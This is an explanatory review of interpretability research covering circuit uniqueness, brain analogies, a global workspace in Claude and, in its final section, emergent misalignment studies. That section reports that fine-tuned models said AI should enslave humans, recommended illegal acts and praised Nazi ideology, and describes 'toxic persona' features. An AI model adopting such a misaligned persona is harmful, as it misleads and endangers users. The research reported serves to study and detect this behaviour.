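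The researchers then searched this core for the smallest circuit that still worked and found a chain of three connections, which runs from the input to the MLP block in layer 0, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. This chain chose the right name 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

In Wang and colleagues' study, head 7 in layer 10 was one of the two heads that lower the score of the correct name. The short chain includes the input that determines what the head copies, but not the inputs that determine where it attends, so the head presumably attends equally to every word. If it lowers the score of each name it attends to, it will lower "John" more than "Mary", because "John" appears twice. The short chain would then usually give the right answer, but by using a head that lowers the right answer's score in the intact model.

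Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent. These results are hard to explain if the connections matter only as a chain, because removing one would break it. The same components may also influence the answer by other routes.

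When the researchers prohibited all three connections, their search found no circuit with more than 80 percent accuracy on the whole task. The search succeeded only when they split the sentences into two groups by whether the correct name came first or second. That success is weak evidence for an alternative mechanism, because in a group where the correct name always comes first, a circuit can score perfectly by always favouring the first name, without detecting that the other name repeats.

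### The argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that models should have many circuits for a task. They assume that each connection adds a fixed amount to the model's scores, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. They then divide the possible sums into small boxes. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must fall into the same box and produce nearly the same scores. A further counting condition ensures that at least one such pair shares few connections. If the model is confident enough in its answers, the small difference in scores won't change any of them.

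The counting condition is hard to meet. In the proof, each head and each MLP block counts as one connection, which gives 156 for GPT-2 small. There are at most about 10⁴⁶ circuits of any given size. But each additional prompt multiplies the number of boxes, by up to 157 if a circuit has 78 connections and a box is as wide as the largest effect a single connection can have. With 21 prompts, there could therefore be more boxes than circuits. The guarantee would no longer apply, although similar circuits might still exist.

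The counting also shows less than the theorem states, because two circuits in the same box agree with each other but could both differ from the full model. The proof rules this out by assuming that every circuit it covers scores close to the full model. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

### When a circuit has little to reproduce

Alternative circuits seem to be more common when they have to reproduce less of the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues found evidence of this with another search method, Edge Pruning. When circuits for the indirect object task had to match the full model's predictions for every possible next word, the least similar pair overlapped by 34 percent. When the circuits only had to prefer the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4 percent.

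In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in networks small enough to check nearly every circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced this perfectly.

Each circuit also had many possible interpretations. A network can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the two inputs are not both 1. It can also check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The researchers tried to label every neuron in a circuit with a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activations. On average, 536 complete sets of labels fitted each circuit.

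When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000. When they trained one network on several logical operations at once, the number fell as they added operations, up to four. We would expect both results if spare capacity creates alternative circuits and additional tasks use up that capacity. A large language model has far more capacity than these networks but also learns far more tasks, so the experiments don't show which effect should dominate there.

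The totals are also higher than the number of separate mechanisms. If a circuit works perfectly, adding a harmless connection usually produces another perfect circuit, and the total includes both. The 85 circuits may therefore include many variations on a few mechanisms.

### Subsets of the "Lion King" neurons

Yavuz looked for alternatives within a single group of neurons. The idea came from the *Lion King* demonstration in Cammarata's essay. Qwen3-32B correctly answered a riddle with "Scar", the villain. With a particular group of 18 neurons removed, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was only 24 percent. With 18 random neurons removed instead, that probability was still 91 percent. The demonstration shows that the group matters, but not whether the model needs all 18 neurons, or whether removing a different group would have the same effect.

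Yavuz wrote 20 questions that each require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered about half of the questions well enough to include. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those recorded when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

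A set of twelve neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference for the right answer was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so the exact figures for the two groups are tentative.

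Simple addition could explain this pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons can reduce the model's preference by 0.5. If the preference is 2.2, any five neurons can reverse it, and the 12 neurons contain two separate groups of five. If the preference is 4.2, reversing it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six, even though each neuron has the same effect as before. In the real models, adding up the effects of single neurons predicted most of the variation between subsets.

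Also, these subsets are sufficient to turn a right answer into a wrong one, whereas a circuit has to produce the right answer. Finding several subsets that can each disrupt a behaviour doesn't mean that the model has several circuits that produce it.

### Many circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits can have different connections and still compute an answer in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is usually the case. Their paper is the best available answer to the stronger reading of Chen and colleagues' results, although they do not present it as a reply, and Jingcheng Niu worked on both papers.

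The task was to copy a word. A prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. The researchers built four sets of prompts, each from words in a different frequency range, and a fifth set that mixed them. They searched for circuits three times per set in each of five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

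The circuits appeared to specialize in rare or common words. In every model, two circuits for the same frequency range overlapped more than two circuits for different ranges. But the difference was small. In the largest model, the overlap was 38.5 percent for the same range and 36.6 percent for different ranges, so even when two searches used the same kind of words, most of the connections they found appeared in only one of the two circuits.

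To find out whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five sets of prompts and added those that appeared only in the circuits for one set, such as rare words. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the words those connections supposedly specialized in, and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 1 point. The extra connections therefore helped with every kind of word.

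Two further results support a shared mechanism. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' accuracy. When the researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt with rare words into one with common words, or the reverse, the model's output followed the copied information at least 94 percent of the time.

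To check whether the method could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorized answer. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. The circuits that the search found for the two rules overlapped by only 21 percent, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes it much less likely that the test missed a large difference between rare and common words.

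The circuits copy through a familiar mechanism, induction heads. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head belonged to the shared part of the circuit. The earlier heads that induction heads rely on were also unusually common there. The same description of copying therefore fits circuits with very different connections.

Some results fit a single mechanism less well than others. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1 percent on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 71.7 percent on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. When they repeated the study with subject-verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between common and rarer words, and the rare-word circuits no longer had an advantage. Both tasks are simple, however, and a broader ability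 could still have several mechanisms.

### What the model uses and what it could use

A search with an overlap penalty looks for a circuit that avoids the connections found so far. Finding one shows that another circuit can produce the behaviour, but it does not show that the model was already using that circuit.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that their alternative circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation". Their own figures make this doubtful. Accuracy fell to 46.2 percent, about the level of guessing, when they removed the first indirect object circuit, and to 45.8 percent when they removed the second. Removing the first circuit left 1,193 of the second's 1,289 connections in place. If the second circuit had been working independently, as each hemisphere of the mouse brain could, the model should still have chosen the right name.

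The two circuits do not behave like independent copies, probably in part because the 96 connections they share are likely to include the core that appeared in all 20 circuits. The search also favoured this result, because its completeness term rewards circuits that the rest of the model cannot replace.

The search may even create solutions that the model never had, because choosing which connections to keep is itself a kind of training. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues showed that a large, untrained image network with random weights contains smaller networks that classify images well. A search through 32,500 connections could likewise assemble a working circuit from parts that do something else in the intact model. The chain through head 7 may be an example. One control would be to run the same search on a copy of GPT-2 with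 shuffled weights. If it found accurate circuits there too, finding one in the real model would be little evidence of what the model had learned.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why searches return different circuits. The search may be unstable, several small circuits may reproduce the same behaviour, or the model itself may contain independent pathways. They found direct evidence for the first two. Their results are also compatible with independent pathways, but they say that only targeted removal of several circuits would provide specific evidence for the third explanation.

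A researcher could also use patching to test whether the intact model relies on two circuits. As the model processes the sentence about Mary, she could replace only the signals on one circuit's connections with those from a sentence whose answer is "Anna". If the model relies on both circuits, patching either one should move its answer towards "Anna". If patching one circuit has no effect, the model probably isn't relying on it for that sentence.

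### Which version of the assumption survives

The assumption that each behaviour has one unique circuit is false if a circuit means an exact list of connections, because even repeated searches on the same kind of prompt return different lists that work equally well. The assumption may still be roughly true at the level of attention heads, since induction heads appear consistently in the copying circuits and the two indirect object circuits share many components.

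The weaker claim, that a behaviour has some small circuit, perhaps one of several, still holds for the narrow tasks that researchers have tested. Chen and colleagues strengthen it, because their circuits work with everything else set to zero and contain less than 4 percent of the model's connections. But a circuit that can produce a behaviour may not be the one that normally produces it.

A behaviour can still have a compact description when its circuit is not unique. "Find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next" describes all 75 copying circuits, even though no single list of connections does. But a compact description may not be unique either, since in the XOR networks two different accounts of the same network can both fit its activations perfectly.

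## How far the comparison with the brain holds

People who doubt that language models contain neat circuits often point to the brain. Their argument has three premises:

1. Brains and language models are both large networks that learn from experience.
2. Neuroscientists have struggled to assign the brain's functions to its parts.
3. Language models share whatever made this difficult.

If all three are true, researchers should expect similar trouble with language models.

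The first premise is true, but the resemblance is loose. Brains also grow under genetic control, so their regions differ in cell types and connections before an animal learns anything. The attention heads in a transformer layer start with the same structure and random weights, so any specialization among them has to come from training.

The second premise is only partly true. Neuroscientists never found a single place in the brain where a rat stores a maze habit, and recordings from mice picked up signals about movement almost everywhere in the brain. But neuroscientists did find areas for faces and for language. The analogy therefore predicts, at most, that some of a model's behaviours are localized and others are not.

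The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Some of neuroscience's difficulties came from the limits of its methods. For example, strokes rarely destroy exactly one region, and researchers cannot undo a lesion and try another. Other difficulties came from the brain's organization, such as redundant parts that take over from damaged ones. Only difficulties of this second kind should carry over to language models.

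### What complete access changes

Researchers can observe a language model far more completely than a brain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight and activation, and concludes that the main obstacle to a theory is the complexity of the networks, not difficulty in observing them. The brain-wide recordings in mice took 139 animals and isolated about 76,000 neurons, whereas a single computer can record all 459,000 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on every token.

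Researchers studying models can also repeat an intervention exactly. They can ablate one attention head, restore it, and ablate another on the same prompt, whereas a neuroscientist usually has to compare different patients or animals, some of which have partly recovered. They can also change one name in a sentence and keep everything else the same, but a neuroscientist can't control what a mouse remembers from the previous trial.

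Complete access to a system doesn't guarantee a correct explanation of it, as Jonas and Kording showed with their fully observable chip. But engineers can explain that chip part by part, so the example is evidence against a method of analysis rather than against the existence of parts that people can understand. Access makes it easy to run the controls that expose such mistakes, but also to try thousands of neurons until some seem to explain a behaviour.

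### The cost of wires

Every connection in a brain needs a physical fibre, and longer fibres take up more space and use more energy. This helps explain why neurons with similar functions often sit together. Neuroscientists have relied on that arrangement. A stroke damages many neighbouring neurons at once and a brain scanner averages over them, so neuroscientists would learn little from either if neighbouring neurons did unrelated things.

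In a transformer, a head in layer 2 can send a signal through the residual stream to layer 40 as easily as to layer 3. The order of the neurons within an MLP block is arbitrary, so shuffling them along with their weights would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

This makes a mechanism harder to find. A neuroscientist who finds one face-selective neuron has a good idea where to look for the next, but finding one relevant neuron in an MLP block doesn't show a researcher where to look for others. Removing the mechanism is no harder, because software can ablate 200 scattered neurons as easily as 200 adjacent ones.

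Researchers can give a model an artificial version of this cost. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a model about the size of GPT-2 small and assigned the 784 outputs of each attention and MLP layer to positions on a grid. As well as predicting text, the model had to minimize

SL = ½(1 − corr(r, d))

where r lists how strongly the activity of each pair of units is correlated, and d lists the inverse of the distance between them. Suppose units A, B and C sit in a row, so that d is 1 for A–B and B–C but ½ for A–C. If their activities have correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, similarity matches closeness perfectly and SL is 0. If the correlations are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the distant pair is too similar and SL rises to 0.75.

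After training, units that responded more strongly to nouns and units that responded more strongly to verbs formed separate clusters. The table gives a standard measure of clustering, with a maximum of 1. Brain scanners blur neighbouring signals together, so Rathi and colleagues also calculated this measure after blurring the models' activity in the same way.

| System | Without blur | With blur |
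|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Model with the spatial cost | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Human brain scans | – | 0.96 |

The spatial penalty clearly had an effect. But blur alone raised the ordinary model's score from 0.11 to 0.60, so blur from the scanner may also account for some of the clustering in the brain scans. The spatially arranged model scored 0.71 on a grammar test, against 0.76 for the ordinary model, though it did slightly better on a set of other language tasks. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) achieved a similar arrangement in two other small language models without a significant loss of performance. *Topoformer* (BinHuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) achieved one by restricting connections to nearby units.

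When it processes nouns, TopoLM may not use the clusters that respond to them, and the main experiments did not remove any clusters to check. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) ran a causal test on an image classifier. They patched the 16 neurons that responded most to a category, such as a breed of dog, and measured how much the classifier's scores changed. In an ordinary network, this changed the scores 1.68 times as much as patching 16 random neurons. In a network trained with a spatial loss, it changed them 2.79 times as much, although single neurons were no more selective than in the ordinary network.

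The spatial penalty therefore seems to concentrate a category's influence in fewer neurons. It is less clear that the penalty also gathers these neurons in one place, because the 16 neurons were only about 6 percent closer together than in the ordinary network.

### Brain-imaging localizers in language models

Fedorenko's method for finding a person's language areas, which compares responses to sentences and to made-up words, also works on a model. Rathi and colleagues gave TopoLM 160 sentences and 160 strings of made-up words and kept the units that responded significantly more to the sentences. These formed several clusters with similar responses, much like the human language areas. Unlike human language areas, the clusters did not respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words. The ordinary model did not reproduce the human pattern either.

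In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same localizer on many language models. Ablating the units it picked out made the models much worse at language tasks, but ablating random units did little harm. Localizers for reasoning and for thinking about other people's beliefs identified specialized units in some models but not in others.

Random units are a weak control here, because the localizer may have selected units that supply a constant signal on normal text, like Yavuz's 12 neurons. Han and colleagues' double dissociation between language and reasoning is better evidence, because the models could mostly still reason without their language neurons.

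*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) lesioned models by removing parameters spread across all the layers, then measured how much worse the models became at predicting people's brain activity, as recorded in scans. The losses were concentrated in the brain's language areas. A distributed lesion in a model can therefore mainly affect predictions for particular brain areas, but this does not tie the effect to a particular part of the model.

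### A global workspace in Claude

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes the brain as many specialized processors that work in parallel and share one small channel, the workspace. Once information enters the workspace, all the processors can use it, and the person can talk about it and reason with it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream would change the stream at the end of the model, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a matrix, J. The expression

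W_U · norm(J·h)

then gives every token in the vocabulary a score, where h is the stream at one position, norm rescales it, and W_U is the matrix that the model itself uses to score possible next tokens. Each token thereby gets a direction in every layer, which on average makes the model more likely to say that token at some point.

Usually only about 25 of these directions were meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the set of activations that such small combinations can produce. The J-space accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, and it had meaningful content only in layers between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through the model.

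When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" became active, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then exchanged the strengths of "spider" and "ant":

h′ = h + (c_ant − c_spider)·v_spider + (c_spider − c_ant)·v_ant

Here each v is a token's direction and each c is its strength. If "spider" has a strength of 3 and "ant" has a strength of 0.2, the exchange subtracts 2.8 of the first direction and adds 2.8 of the second. Exchanging the two changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, the exchange produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

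The directions might still be only one of many places the model could read "spider" from. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues found the full pattern for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split the pattern into a J-space part and a remainder, then repeated the exchange with each part on 90 questions.

| What they exchanged | Share of the pattern's variation | Answers that changed as expected |
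|---|---|---|
| J-space part | about 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its usual value | about 85–90% | 6% |

Most of the pattern therefore had little effect on the answer except through the J-space. A probe trained on the whole pattern could easily have relied on the part that affected the answer least.

Many later computations can use the same direction. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China. In a larger test, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words.

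Claude does not use the J-space for everything. It can track the length of a line of text to break the next line at the right point, and no numbers appear in the J-space while it does so. When Claude was asked for the length of one line, it answered "46", and numbers did appear there. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not affect where Claude broke the line. Where Claude stores the line's length therefore depends on the task.

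In another, less conclusive experiment, removing the ten most active J-space directions at every position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but had essentially no effect on multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment. This is a single dissociation, so two-step questions may simply be easier to disrupt.

Neel Nanda reports in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that he has replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company. He also suggests that shared directions would develop because a concept that many circuits produce and many others use needs a single format. A concept that only one circuit produces and only one uses doesn't need a shared format, so it might not appear in the J-space.

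The J-space consists of directions across ordinary units that also carry everything else, rather than a separate set of components. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, discuss this in the same commentary. Their theory predicts that the brain's workspace has its own neurons, with long fibres that reach distant areas. They think the brain's physical constraints probably favoured dedicated cells, though there are hints from recent recordings that brains may also use overlapping patterns. If they are right about dedicated cells, the brain and the model do a similar job with differently organized parts, and we can infer little about where one does it from where the other does.

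Some of the components that work with the J-space are more localized. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1 percent of attention heads in the workspace layers that seemed best suited to copying J-space content between positions. They then added a concept to the J-space and asked Claude what it noticed. Removing these heads lowered the rate at which Claude named the concept from 54 to 9 percent, while removing random heads did not lower it. In ordinary text, removing the selected heads changed Claude's most likely next word at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads.

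The workspace does not seem to depend on the standard transformer design. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a similar workspace in two models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, a design a little closer to the feedback loops in a brain.

### Complex systems and their parts

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) makes a more general argument than the analogy with the brain. It describes language models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak connections and the whole has properties that the parts lack. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should similarly start with large-scale patterns of activity instead of neurons and circuits.

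They also argue from compression. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could explain the model, a much smaller model could probably have done the same job. They conclude that an explanation short enough to understand must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Finally, they cite the field's past setbacks. Some popular maps of which pixels matter to an image classifier barely changed when researchers randomized its layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tested it on different text. Google DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after a simple baseline beat them at detecting harmful requests.

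The argument about compression is a strong objection to explaining a whole model, but a weaker one to explaining a single behaviour. For example, one sentence can describe how induction heads copy a word, however large the model is. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a circuit that explains a behaviour on typical prompts may be useless for showing that the model will never misbehave on a strange one.

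Meteorologists explain storms with fronts and pressure systems, which are parts at a larger scale, so the analogy with weather doesn't rule out parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend representation engineering, in which researchers find and change patterns across many neurons. Researchers who use this method are also looking for something compact that controls a behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject circuits of neurons but not compact descriptions in some basis.

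Simon and colleagues also consider models complex, but they expect simple laws to describe models' overall behaviour. They compare a theory based on such laws to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They expect the theory and mechanistic interpretability to help each other.

The record has also improved since the essay appeared in May 2025, with the identification of 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement and the J-space experiments. Neither explains a whole model, so they don't refute the essay's main argument, but they make it harder to claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

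### The level of explanation as a hypothesis

Hendrycks and Hiscott choose a level of explanation in advance, and so do many of the researchers they criticize. Hu and colleagues argue that neuroscience made progress partly by treating that choice as a hypothesis. Neuroscientists first looked for single cells that represented objects, then looked for patterns across populations of cells, and then studied how those patterns change over time.

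Studying only single neurons or only populations can mislead. In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, researchers could still decode what an animal's task required after excluding every neuron selective for it. In artificial networks, a neuron's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to its importance. But removing certain single neurons with a clear meaning does change a network's output, so populations are not always the right level to study either.

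Two of their other rules are familiar distinctions, between information that is present and information that the system uses, and between whether a part matters and what it does. They illustrate the first with human vision, where people's category judgements match only some of the brain areas from which researchers can decode the category. Hu and colleagues also recommend that researchers:

- Check how much a finding depends on the way it was measured.
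- Once several parts have known roles, test how they depend on each other.
- Look for what stays the same when training or model size changes, and reconsider the level of explanation if the parts change but the algorithm doesn't.

Choosing a level freely carries the same risk as choosing a basis freely, so a researcher should decide beforehand what result would make her abandon a level. Hu and colleagues suggest testing the adjacent levels. For example, someone who finds 20 neurons that seem to make a model hide its mistakes could leave them alone and patch the other neurons in the same layers. If that changes the behaviour just as much, the 20 neurons were only a sample of a wider pattern.

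## Broad misalignment and character traits

Training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. This is a good test case for the search for circuits because the behaviour is broad but its cause is known, so researchers can compare the model before and after the training and look for what changed.

### Training on insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the effect, which became public in February 2025, along with later results. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 programming requests, each answered without comment with code that had a security hole. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected. But in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code, it also said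 that AI should enslave humans, recommended illegal acts and praised Nazi ideology. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same insecure code also did not have this effect if the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from both the code and the apparent intent behind it.

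The misalignment is broad but uneven. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, models gave misaligned answers more often, even models that had seemed unaffected.

### How to compute a difference of means

Many researchers have looked for a direction behind this behaviour, usually by taking a difference of means. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, start with N prompts, each paired with a misaligned and an aligned answer. They run the model on both answers and average the residual stream at one layer over the tokens of each. The direction is

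v = ((m₁ − a₁) + (m₂ − a₂) + … + (m_N − a_N)) / N

where mᵢ is the average for the misaligned answer to prompt i and aᵢ is the average for the aligned one. Dividing v by its length gives a direction u of length 1. Ablating this direction changes an activation h to h′ = h − (h·u)u. For example, if misaligned answers average (4, 1) and aligned ones average (1, 1), then v is (3, 0) and u is (1, 0). Ablating u turns an activation of (2, 5) into (0, 5).

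The result contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of answers. If the misaligned answers are also shorter and ruder, v will partly represent length and rudeness.

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, use a similar contrast. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the contrast comes from instructing the same model to be evil in one condition and kind in the other. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along such vectors, which could account for emergent misalignment.

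Also in 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues computed directions for models they had fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice. The cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, whereas two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near 0. The team also used a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another, which is stronger evidence that the models share something relevant to the behaviour.

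### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead found directions with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 percent of answers coherent.

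The strongest feature was one they named "toxic persona". In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it was active on role-play jailbreaks. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

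Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters when it first trained on human text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a score for each answer, which carries far less information than an example to copy, but rewarding bad advice still caused broad misalignment. This provides some support for the proposal, because the result would be easier to explain if the model already had a representation of a bad character.

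In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

These results support a compact description that involves several directions. Most of GPT-4o's other nine features concerned sarcasm or fiction. Obviously bad advice activated sarcasm features, subtly bad advice activated one for understatement, and insecure code produced the most unusual combination of features. Steering with the "toxic persona" feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned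 model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

Suppressing misalignment by subtracting a feature is also weaker evidence than suppressing it by ablating the feature. Wang and colleagues chose how much to subtract, so they may have pushed a model well past its original state, towards the opposite of a toxic character. That could suppress misalignment even if the feature hadn't caused it.

### Directions that do not transfer

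Li and colleagues tested whether the directions are still similar when the training data are less alike. They used two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and averaged the similarities over layers. One of their training sets contained expressions of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on such data can also cause emergent misalignment.

| Model | Training sets | Average similarity |
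|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Directions from advice and ordinary chat are similar to each other but not to directions from code. Format also affects behaviour, as switching data between advice and code without changing the content reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average.

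The similarities, whether high or low, don't show whether the models share a representation of misalignment. Suppose each of two directions is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, with the shared part and the two separate parts all at right angles to one another. If the shared part has length 2 and each separate part has length 1, the similarity is 0.8, but the shared part could represent either misalignment or the style of short, confident advice. If the shared part has length 1 and each separate part has length 3, the similarity is only 0.1, even if the shared part represents misalignment in both models.

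Interventions are more informative. Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time after training on bad medical advice. Ablating the direction found in this model lowered the rate to 1.30 percent, but ablating the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent. Li and colleagues report this for only one pair of models and one layer, but it shows that ablating a direction found in one misaligned model can make another more misaligned.

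They offer a different explanation, in which bad behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Using the model's activations before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each of 822 prompts and the average training prompt. The fine-tuned model tended to give more evil answers to closer prompts, with a rank correlation between distance and evilness that averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so answers to individual prompts are probably less predictable.

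Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. When they instructed four models to be evil, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08, but the correlation was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo. Olmo's correlation after fine-tuning on insecure code was −0.65, so in at least one model the evil instruction and the fine-tuning produced similar patterns.

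The two explanations are also compatible. Fine-tuning could strengthen a persona feature most on prompts that resemble the training data. A prompt's distance from the training data would then predict how strongly the change in that feature appears.

### A missing signature in the weights

In 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues looked for signs of emergent misalignment in a model's weights. They fine-tuned the model by training only a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the frozen model. They reported that the adapter changed direction sharply during training, with a matching transition in the model's behaviour.

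In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on alternating phases of bad and good financial advice. At each step, they compared the adapter's position five steps earlier with its position five steps later. Their measure is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they reverse. It spiked around step 200 of the first phase without a matching change in misalignment. In later phases it rose and fell whether the model was getting better or worse. They conclude there is little evidence of a stable internal signature.

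This provides little evidence about persona features, because Rao and colleagues examined adapter weights and the size of training updates, not directions in the model's activations. Two adapters could change differently during training and still strengthen the same feature.

In their behavioural tests, 40 examples of good advice at first seemed to undo the model's misalignment and even protect it from later bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers equalized the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again. A difference of means computed from data with unequal lengths could easily pick up length as well.

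### Attention heads in three misaligned models

If misaligned models share a direction, they may also share the components that write to it. To look for such components, Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. They computed a direction for each copy from the same 50 pairs of answers and chose layer 23, where each copy had clearly shifted towards its own direction.

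They then tested each of the 368 attention heads in earlier layers by copying its output from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measuring how much closer this brought the residual stream to the direction at layer 23. Heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18 ranked in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. If each top five were random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.001.

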